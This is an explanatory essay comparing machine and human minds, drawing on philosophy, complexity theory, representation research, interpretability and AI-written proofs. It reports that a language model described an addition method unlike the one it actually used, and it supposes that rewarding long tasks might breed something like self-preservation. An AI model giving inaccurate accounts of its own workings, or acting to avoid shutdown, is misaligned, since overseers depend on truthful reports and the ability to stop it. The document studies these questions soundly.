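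Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever method, and emulates it if it also uses the same method. Suppose one person sorts a hand of cards by repeatedly picking out the lowest card, and another takes the cards in order and slots each into its proper place. They simulate each other because they end up with the same sorted hand, but neither emulates the other. A machine could simulate or emulate a human mind without being made of the same material, just as clocks can keep time with a pendulum, a quartz crystal or falling sand.

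Both sides compare AI with aeroplanes. Kelly calls a propeller and a fixed wing "alien flying", because no animal flies that way. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that we still don't understand feathers but we can fly. These remarks are compatible, since an aeroplane does what a bird does by different means. The hardware argument is good evidence that machines will often work differently inside, and some reason to expect different abilities wherever speed or memory matters. Kelly's example is a search engine, which can store every word on six billion web pages.

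### How fast minds can communicate

Lawrence thinks the most important difference is how quickly people and computers can share information. He measures information in bits, where one bit is what you gain from learning the result of a coin toss. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that an average English word carries about 12 bits. A speaker who says 160 words a minute therefore communicates about 2,000 bits a minute.

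| | Bits a minute |
|---|---|
| Jean-Dominique Bauby | 6 |
| A person giving a talk | about 2,000 |
| A computer | 600 billion |

Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, had a stroke in 1995 that left him able to move only his left eyelid. He wrote a book by blinking, at two minutes a word. The communication rate for computers, which comes from slides Lawrence prepared for a July 2026 talk, is 300 million times the rate for a person speaking, so compared with computers, we are all nearly as locked in as Bauby was.

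People also have far more to communicate than they can say. Lawrence puts the brain's computing at about a billion billion calculations a second and asks how long it would take to report one second's worth. A computer would need minutes to report its own calculations. For a person, he gives 5 billion years in one place and 15 billion in another. If each calculation took one bit to report, it would take about a billion years. The exact figure matters less than the underlying assumption that everything the neurons do is something a person might want to share.

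Lawrence infers that much of human intelligence exists to get around this limit. Because people can say so little, they have to guess the rest from context by imagining one another's minds. For example, British drivers flash their headlights at a junction to let someone else go first, but Italian drivers do it to warn that they are coming through. A reader needs only six words, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", to imagine a family's grief. Computers never had to overcome such a limit, so he thinks they can only imitate this kind of intelligence, as a plastic plant imitates a real one.

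The best reply is that any machine that deals with people is subject to the human limit. A language model has to work out what a person means from a few typed words, and it learned from text whose writers expected readers to fill in the gaps. In 2019, Lawrence wrote that a computer couldn't understand the story about the shoes, but language models now readily explain that the baby has probably died. He could answer that they are only imitating understanding, but then they would differ from us in their origin or internal workings rather than in what they can do.

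Bandwidth makes a clearer difference to what machines can share with one another. A trained network is a long list of numbers that anyone with the file can copy, so a company can give a million machines whatever one of them has learned. A teacher can't copy her French into a pupil's head this way. At 600 billion bits a minute, copying a network of a trillion bits takes 100 seconds. A person talking at 2,000 bits a minute would need about 950 years to pass on as much.

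### Bodies and needs

Humans have bodies that they have to keep alive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that people understand situations through their bodies and their concerns, and that a set of rules can't replace these. Kelly similarly writes that we think with our whole bodies, and cites research on how the gut's nervous system guides decisions.

Some biologists have developed this into an argument about computation. It relies on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, an action that something makes possible for a particular creature. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on. According to *Naturalizing relevance realization*, organisms set their own goals because they have to keep themselves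 alive, and these goals determine which affordances matter. Acting on an affordance can change the goals. The paper concludes that no algorithm can completely capture how an organism works out what is relevant to it.

Existing traits can also gain new uses as life evolves. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any could fly. Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli, quoted in *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology*, call such possible uses affordances "seized by heritable variation and natural selection". In *Emergence of Organisms* (Roli and Kauffman, 2020), they acknowledge that robots can already plan, learn and explore hostile places, but think a huge gap remains between artificial systems and the evolution of life.

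Nobody could list every possible use of a feather or a mug in advance, but a program doesn't need a complete list to find a new use, just as a chess program doesn't need a list of every position to find a good move. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a robot that would discover what objects are good for by handling them and remembering which actions led to which sensations. The proposal is only a design, so it doesn't show that machines can match animals at finding new uses, though it does show that the lack of a complete list isn't a decisive objection to the possibility.

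The argument from bodies is more persuasive about motives. A robot may have to find a charger, but someone can recharge it if its battery runs out, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies. Engineers could build a machine that feels hunger or fear, or something like them, but they usually have no reason to. So we can't expect a machine to care about its own survival for the reasons that animals do.

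### Can mathematics model a human mind?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also start from the fact that people are organisms, but they conclude that AGI is impossible. They have defended this view in two editions of a book. Following Rapaport's reconstruction, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that accurately predicts how a complex system will behave.
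3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. So no machine will ever have human-level intelligence.

The second step depends on the idea that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round, but a player who wins once and loses once has 90% of what she started with. If everyone starts with £100, a typical player has 52 pence after 100 rounds, while a few extremely lucky players raise the average to about £13,000.

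Machine learning normally relies on new data coming from the same source as the training data. If the source keeps changing, a system that did very well in training may do badly later. Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour is always changing in this way, so nobody can collect an adequate sample of it.

However, a few lines of code can model Peters's gamble perfectly even though it is non-ergodic, so being non-ergodic isn't enough to put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, which they say lacks regular patterns. But human behaviour has many regular patterns, including grammar, and they accept that language models capture most of grammar. Their argument about changing data shows only that a machine that succeeds in training might fail later.

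Rapaport, replying to the first edition of the book, objects that "cannot" has two meanings in the argument. It may mean that no mathematics we now have can model the brain, or that no mathematics ever could. The conclusion requires the second meaning, but the evidence supports only the first. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof about brains comparable to Turing's proof that no general method can tell which programs will stop. In the book, they appeal instead to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics was possible. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

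He also denies that an intelligent machine would need a perfect model of anything. People drive with a very incomplete understanding of traffic, and a self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. An intelligent machine would not have to emulate a brain either, since it could produce intelligent behaviour by another method.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer a different objection, that a computer could simulate a brain because brains are physical. David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. They are right that nobody can measure it, but this is a practical obstacle, as Rapaport would expect.

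Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events, so it couldn't predict an open and changing world. But a living brain also follows only one course, and an exact copy would cope with the world as well as the original. They themselves say that human brains are entirely physical and can respond well to non-ergodic events without preparation. So at least one kind of physical system can do this, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model.

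If they were right, machines would lack people's ability to handle truly new situations. They predict that tests on material absent from a model's training will reveal this. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 is only limited evidence against the prediction, because each game has fixed rules, unlike everyday life.

### Evolution and training

Karpathy attributes the unusual motives of language models to their training, which put them under very different pressures from those of natural selection. Lawrence makes a related argument about robustness. He describes evolution as "non-survival of the non-fit" and says the first rule of a natural system is "don't be stupid". Living things have a great deal of spare capacity because an organism has to survive before it can benefit from being efficient. An engineer designing a water pump, by contrast, tries to use as few parts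 as possible, so the pump has one route for the water.

Machines designed for one objective can therefore fail in ways nobody foresaw. Lawrence's nine-year-old asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for a trillion to the power of a thousand, minus one. The answer is a row of 12,000 nines, and Siri read them out for half an hour. Siri had done the calculation correctly, but an animal that kept at one task for half an hour, unable to stop, wouldn't live long.

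A language model resembles a pump less than Siri did, because engineers don't choose its parts one by one and it learns from a huge variety of examples. Companies also stop selling models that fail too often, which is a kind of selection for robustness. Different pressures can favour the same trait. For example, a machine can't finish a long task if someone switches it off, so rewarding machines for finishing long tasks might produce something like self-preservation, even though they didn't evolve under threat from predators.

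Selection by people may even make machines more compatible with us. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and dogs are now very good at reading human gestures. Machines and animals have different origins, so it is reasonable to expect some of their motives to differ, but we can't work out which ones from their origins alone.

### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that the human mind is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists. The engineer only has to find it.

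The program has to meet this standard:

P(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program A does in a situation s, B_s is the set of things people might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The vertical lines mean the number of items in a set. If people might do any of 5 things out of 100, a random choice would look human 5% of the time. The program has to beat chance by a small margin, ε, which can shrink as n, the number of bits it takes to describe a situation, grows, but not too quickly.

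Van Rooij and colleagues call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of bits in the input. If a method takes n³ steps, going from 10 bits to 100 raises the number of steps from a thousand to a million. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the number rises from about a thousand to about 10^30.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists.
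2. Take a source of data in which each string of bits has the answer 0 or 1. Someone promises that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable.
3. Give these data to the learning method, treating the strings as situations and the answers as human behaviour.
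4. Test the resulting program on new data. If it beats guessing, a short program can predict the answers. If repeated attempts all fail, no short program can.
5. This would be a fast way of solving Hirahara's problem, so the learning method can't exist.

Hirahara's problem is intractable only if a large family of other problems is too, but nearly all computer scientists believe those problems are intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may seem human but will behave differently from people in a vast number of situations.

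Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but in the proof its data can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on Hirahara's data, in which case there is no contradiction. If we instead require the method to work on all such data, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

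Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, although a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than average grey. These tasks are learnable because their data have structure, and human behaviour has structure too. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

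A defender could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include some patterns that are too hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that the patterns may become much easier to learn if the data include their working. If the data leave out the working, the test may be unfair. Nobody could learn to predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret key, but this doesn't show that her behaviour is beyond the reach of machines in any interesting sense.

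He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, we can learn little about the data we have from a result about all possible data. Children learn to behave like the people around them because they are born with brains that suit the task. The theorem doesn't address whether engineers can give machines a suitable inductive bias, which depends on facts about engineering and human beings. If the proof had worked, it would have shown a difference in behaviour, and so in abilities, but not how the machines worked inside.

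### The case for convergence

One reason to expect machines to become more like us, however, is that they have to deal with the same world. Guerzhoy notes that natural images have a hierarchical structure, which does not depend on what the viewer is made of. Objects have parts, and the parts have edges. A ball that rolls behind a sofa also usually comes out at the other end, so a system that predicts what it will see next will do better if it keeps track of the ball while it is hidden, as people do.

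Machines also face some of the same problems as humans. No mind has time to consider everything, so each must decide what to ignore. Rapaport quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". He also cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argues that thinking must leave things out because a mind that took in every detail could not act. On this view, any intelligent machine will need something like attention, memory and general concepts. Even Kelly expects some traits of human thinking to be common among minds, as symmetrical bodies are among animals.

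A shared problem may have several good solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes that focus light through a lens onto a retina, but insects see with compound eyes, which are very different. Even the octopus eye differs from ours in having no blind spot. We have one because our nerve fibres run in front of the retina and must pass through it. We might likewise expect machines to share the broad outlines of human thinking and differ in the details. They may differ more where their limits are unlike ours, since a machine that can store six billion web pages has less need to choose what to remember.

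The third reason applies mainly to language models, which learn from human writing. People write about what they notice, what they want and how they reach their conclusions. A model can better predict what a character in a play will say next if it keeps track of what she knows and what she is trying to hide. It could therefore acquire human concepts and ways of reasoning without sharing our ancestry, our bodies or our hardware. This reason is stronger than the other two because it only requires the model to learn from people who think in human ways, even if human thinking isn't the best solution to any problem.

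Training on human writing is a weaker reason to expect human motives. An actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone, and a model might similarly predict angry or ambitious people without having motives like theirs. The influence of human writing may also fade as developers rely more on rewards for correct answers. These rewards don't depend on whether the model reached the answer as a person would, so the model can find methods that no person has used.

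Convergence is therefore most plausible for internal representations and everyday abilities. If it is happening, artificial networks should represent faces, objects and words in some of the ways people do. *How AI can advance psychological science* argues that these networks already produce human-like representations, and recommends that psychologists use them as models of the mind.

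## Do present AI systems think as people do?

Researchers have tested whether machines are becoming more like us by comparing how machines and people represent things, what steps they follow, and what they get right and wrong. The results differ a good deal between comparisons.

### Do networks converge on the same representation?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as the input's position on a map with many dimensions. A network that classifies pictures might put two beagles close together and a van far away. The individual numbers mean different things in different networks, so researchers compare the maps by checking which inputs each one places close together.

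Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and training methods. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a sleeping beagle and the sentence "a beagle is asleep on the sofa" are like two shadows of one scene. A network that learns only from pictures and another that learns only from text might therefore end up with similar models of the world.

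Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks. Those that did well on many visual tasks had similar maps, while the maps of weaker networks varied more. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its map of the captions resembled the vision networks' maps of the pictures.

They measured resemblance by counting shared neighbours. For each item i, they listed the k nearest items on each map and worked out what share of the two lists overlapped:

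sᵢ = |A ∩ B| / k

Here A is the set of the k pictures nearest to picture i, B is the set of the k captions nearest to caption i, and |A ∩ B| is the number of items in both sets. If k is 10 and the sets share three items, the score is 0.3. The final score is the average over all items. With the 1,024 items in the test, unrelated maps would score about 0.01.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this test with one vision network and one language model and found a score of 0.135, meaning that a picture and its caption had, on average, between one and two of their ten neighbours in common. The score fell to 0.008 when they searched 15 million items for neighbours instead of 1,024. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly large collections.

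In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a sports car may be the only other car, so both networks match the photograph to it. In a large collection, the vision network can find cars at the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car, so their matches differ even though both are sensible.

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, agreement hardly changed as the collection grew. The two kinds of network seem to group things into the same broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but arrange the things within each category differently.

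Koepke and colleagues tested whether agreement was low because the captions left too much out, using captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, well below the level of agreement between two vision networks.

Researchers differ on whether agreement between vision and language models is still rising. Koepke and colleagues found that it had levelled off among recent language models that do well on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it still rises with newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models agree with each other much less than two models of the same kind do.

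### Why the score depends on the measure

There are many ways to compare two maps, and they can give very different answers. Suppose two systems place a beagle, a wolf, a car and a van at these distances from one another:

| Pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle and wolf | 3 | 4 |
| Car and van | 4 | 3 |
| Wolf and van | 7 | 10 |
| Wolf and car | 8 | 9 |
| Beagle and van | 9 | 8 |
| Beagle and car | 10 | 7 |

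In both systems, the beagle and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the van, so the systems match perfectly if we compare nearest neighbours. The correlation between their distances is 0.72, but the correlation between the rankings of those distances is only 0.37. All three results are correct, because both systems separate the animals from the vehicles but differ in almost every other way.

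Koepke and colleagues found a similar gap in real networks. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the largest contrasts in the data, the agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of that between two vision networks. Measured by RSA, which compares the rankings of all the distances, it was only 51–58%.

Some measures of similarity are also biased towards large networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that two unrelated networks can look similar by luck if they represent each example as a long list of numbers and are compared on only a few examples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

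Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and measuring similarity again many times. If τ is the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is:

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, if the raw score s is 0.5 and τ is 0.2, the corrected score is 0.375. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Similarity measured by CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how good the language model was before the correction, and 0.45 after it. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

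Koepke and colleagues reply that even this result is about broad categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks shared neighbours among the least demanding ways of comparing networks. Shuffling also can't rule out spurious correlations, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues may produce some of the agreement. If Wikipedia's photographs of footballers mostly have green backgrounds, for example, a vision network could group them by the grass while a language model groups the captions by the word "football".

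The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks agree on the outlines of the world.

### Do networks represent things as people do?

Two networks can resemble each other and still differ from us, so researchers also need to compare networks with people. Huh and colleagues cite research showing that artificial networks resemble brains in some ways, including a 2014 study in which networks that recognised objects better also better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes checking whether whatever makes networks resemble one another also makes them resemble brains, as it should if brains and networks are all approaching the same representation. But Gröger and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can completely change which networks look most like brains.

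Another approach is to have people and networks sort the same objects. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) does this with an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that fits least well. For a network, the researchers work out which two pictures it represents most similarly and count the third as the odd one out. From a very large number of choices, they can infer which properties matter most.

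In one study, an image network relied much more than people did on how things look, and less on what they are. Asked to pick the odd one out from an orange, a basketball and a banana, a system that goes by appearance might choose the banana, whereas most people would choose the basketball. Even the network's dimensions that seemed easy to interpret, such as one that responded to a particular kind of object, often didn't match the human ones when compared closely.

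This network learned from labelled photographs. Du and colleagues gave the same kind of task to language models, including one that could also process pictures, and reported in 2025 that the results were much closer to people's. The models' choices reflected 66 dimensions, most of which people could easily interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. We would expect this if models pick up human concepts from human writing. It is weaker evidence about how they process images, because a model can learn from text alone that oranges and bananas are both fruit.

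Researchers can also use metamers to look for differences that ordinary pictures would never reveal. *MAME*, a study of how to generate metamers, explains that they are physically different things that a particular system treats as the same. For example, a computer screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and our eyes can't tell this mixture from the yellow light of a sodium street lamp.

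Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise images or sounds. For an image network, they recorded the activity that a natural image produced at one layer. They then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that layer, so the later layers responded to both images in almost the same way. Finally, they asked people what the new image showed.

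People could usually recognise metamers from the early layers, but those from the late layers often looked like noise. Changes to the networks' training made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't remove the difference between networks and people. Networks also often failed to recognise metamers made from other networks. So each network ignores some differences that affect how people and other networks recognise things, which counts against the idea that all good networks represent the world in the same way.

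These images are very unlike anything a camera would produce, so we can't infer much from them about how often a network will disagree with us about ordinary photographs. We also can't do the experiment in reverse, since nobody can record and match all the activity in a human brain. If we could, we might find images that look identical to us and completely different to a machine. But Feather and colleagues did find a difference in internal workings that the standard comparisons with brains had not detected. Networks that did well on those comparisons didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers.

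### How a language model adds two numbers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the network out of parts that are easier to interpret, then followed how each part affected the others. The model used two routes at the same time:

- One route estimated the size of the answer.
- The other worked out the last digit. It had a part that responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, which means the answer must end in 5.

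If the first route puts the answer between 88 and 97, the answer is 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to do addition by getting the answers right, and nothing in its training forced its explanation to match its method.

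People are also bad at reporting how they think, so this makes the model less alien than it may sound. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. The two routes also have human counterparts. Most adults know by heart that 6 plus 9 is 15, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that our brains handle estimates and exact arithmetic in different ways.

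The researchers said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The trace also shows only how one model does one sum, and later models may do it differently, especially if they write out their working first.

### Why matching behaviour doesn't show matching mechanism

In Rapaport's terms, someone using the school method simulates Claude 3.5 Haiku but doesn't emulate it, because the two reach 95 in different ways. Even the same mistake may not reveal which method was used. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so does a model whose estimate is ten too low, because it still gets the last digit right by its other route.

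We can learn more from a pattern of mistakes. Someone whose only mistake is forgetting to carry will get 32 plus 41 right, because there is nothing to carry, but a model that estimates poorly might get it wrong. Response times help too, since a person using the school method usually takes longer to add longer numbers. The best evidence comes from changing part of the system and seeing what happens, as Anthropic's researchers do when they increase or reduce activity in parts of a network.

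Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from a website where people had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, and the other learned to copy the finished picture by the standard training method. Although their outputs were almost identical, changing a single connection in the first network could open or close the skull's mouth, whereas similar changes in the second just distorted the picture.

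Behaviour is still evidence of how a system thinks. If two systems give the same answers to thousands of varied questions and make the same mistakes, they are more likely to share a method.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a system that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. This makes it a good test of whether machines arrive at human ideas independently. In 2022, researchers reported that they could detect many familiar chess concepts in its internal activity, such as which side has more valuable pieces and whether a king is in danger. AlphaZero developed these concepts on its own, presumably because they help win games.

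Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether it had also found concepts that people lacked. Their study, which appeared in its final form in 2025, went as follows:

1. They looked for directions on AlphaZero's internal map that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives. Each direction was a possible concept.
2. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to a weaker version of AlphaZero by giving it examples.
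3. They also checked that the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players.
4. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve chess puzzles that used the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four did better on the new puzzles than they had at the start. They had no explanation in words, so they had to work out from the moves what AlphaZero was doing.

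Only four people took part, and some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. But the result suggests that a machine can have ideas that are new to the best human players but that they can still learn. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are like this, because the second step removed any concept that was hard to teach, and those are the ones most likely to be beyond us.

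### Do AI-written proofs read like human ones?

A mathematical proof sets out reasoning in full, so proofs by AI might seem the best place to see whether machines reason as people do. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979.

The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have more products to combine, and a grid with 20 rows has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18. A shortcut gives the determinant of a grid that size in only a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

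Experts recognised the methods in these proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and handles one by diagonalisation. Georg Cantor used this method in 1891 to show that no list can include every endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any such list, he built a sequence that differs from the first sequence in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it cannot be on the list. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book" and thinks that OpenAI's proof uses similar techniques.

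The proof's method was less familiar. Geometric Complexity Theory, the best-known human programme for attacking the problem, relied on advanced algebraic geometry, but Fortnow says that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. This is weak evidence of an unusual way of thinking, because human mathematicians also sometimes solve a problem without using the most popular approach.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that seemed much stranger. It was of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes text messages in which Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, gave her first impressions. She said the proof read as if someone on psychedelics had written it, and called its central construction "some alien craziness". She found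 many of the citations irrelevant and couldn't follow the paper without help from an AI. But she thought there was a lot to learn from it, and that a more natural proof might exist.

She had separate complaints about the idea and the writing. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), points out that human proofs are often badly written too. As a student in 1985, he spent many hours checking a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none to offer. He never fully understood the original proof of another famous result, the PCP theorem, though Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof. He thinks Claude writes proofs up better than OpenAI's unreleased model, even if it is perhaps not as good at finding them. So bad writing may reflect a particular model more than it reflects machine thought.

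People also affect how readable these proofs are. Faisal reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation of the 70-page paper. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is at the other extreme. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced it with Claude and released it in November 2026 as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code is 17.4 million lines long.

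Mathematicians have struggled to understand that proof, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge made it long on purpose because he finds big numbers funny, and that he expects most of it to be unnecessary. Alpöge first said a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that the real figure was 60,000.

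A finished proof is also a poor record of how it was found. Mathematicians usually leave out their false starts, and a model can search one way and present the result another way. These proofs show that machines can combine familiar tools into constructions that surprise experts. To find out whether machines reason like mathematicians, we would have to study the search as well as the result.

### Jagged abilities

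Karpathy uses "jagged" to mean uneven by human standards. Almost everyone is better at adding two numbers than at proving theorems, so a machine with the same pattern wouldn't be jagged.

One way to measure jaggedness is to subtract the average person's score from the machine's score on each task, then see how much the differences vary. Here are two imaginary machines:

| Task | Machine A compared with people | Machine B compared with people |
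|---|---|---|
| Translation | +20 | +40 |
| Algebra | +20 | +40 |
| Reading a clock | +20 | 0 |
| Planning a journey | +20 | 0 |
| Average | +20 | +20 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 20 |

Both machines beat people by the same amount on average, but only B is jagged. If the table showed people's scores relative to B's instead, the plus signs would become minus signs and the standard deviation would still be 20, so by this measure people are as jagged compared with B as B is compared with people.

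OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours. But their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs (watching for signs of trouble while a model learns) and only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

The gap is large, but it doesn't directly measure jaggedness, because there are no matching success rates for people. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over. If they give agents only the routine part of monitoring and the hardest part of coding, the gap will look bigger than it is. A proper comparison would give people and agents the same tasks.

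In August 2026, Gowers argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models were not yet better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, they would be producing a flood of results because they work so fast. He had no neat rule for which problems suited them, but he rejected the suggestion that they are good only at finding counterexamples.

Two months later, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems. Moshkovitz complains that the system that proved the Unique Games Conjecture also filled the paper with irrelevant citations. This is evidence of jaggedness, because any competent graduate student can cite the right papers. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, but that isn't evidence of jaggedness, since people had solved none of them.

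### Do machines make the same mistakes as people?

Two systems can have the same score and get completely different questions wrong. To detect this, Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 a measure they called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a machine each get 90% of questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 81% of questions and both to be wrong on 1%, so they should agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. If they agree on only 82%, κ is 0, even though their scores are the same.

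Geirhos and colleagues compared the mistakes that people and image networks made on the same pictures. People tended to get the same pictures wrong as other people, and networks made very similar mistakes to one another. But the overlap between people's mistakes and networks' mistakes was only slightly greater than chance. The researchers concluded that people and networks probably used very different strategies.

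Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggested that one difference was that people relied more on shape and networks more on texture. They made pictures in which an object had the wrong surface, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network chose it about 22% of the time. Later networks with much more training became more like people, and in 2023 Google reported a very large one that chose the shape 87% of the time. In a 2021 follow-up, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with more training data had nearly caught up with people at recognising distorted pictures but still made different mistakes, so machines can become as accurate as people before they become similar to them.

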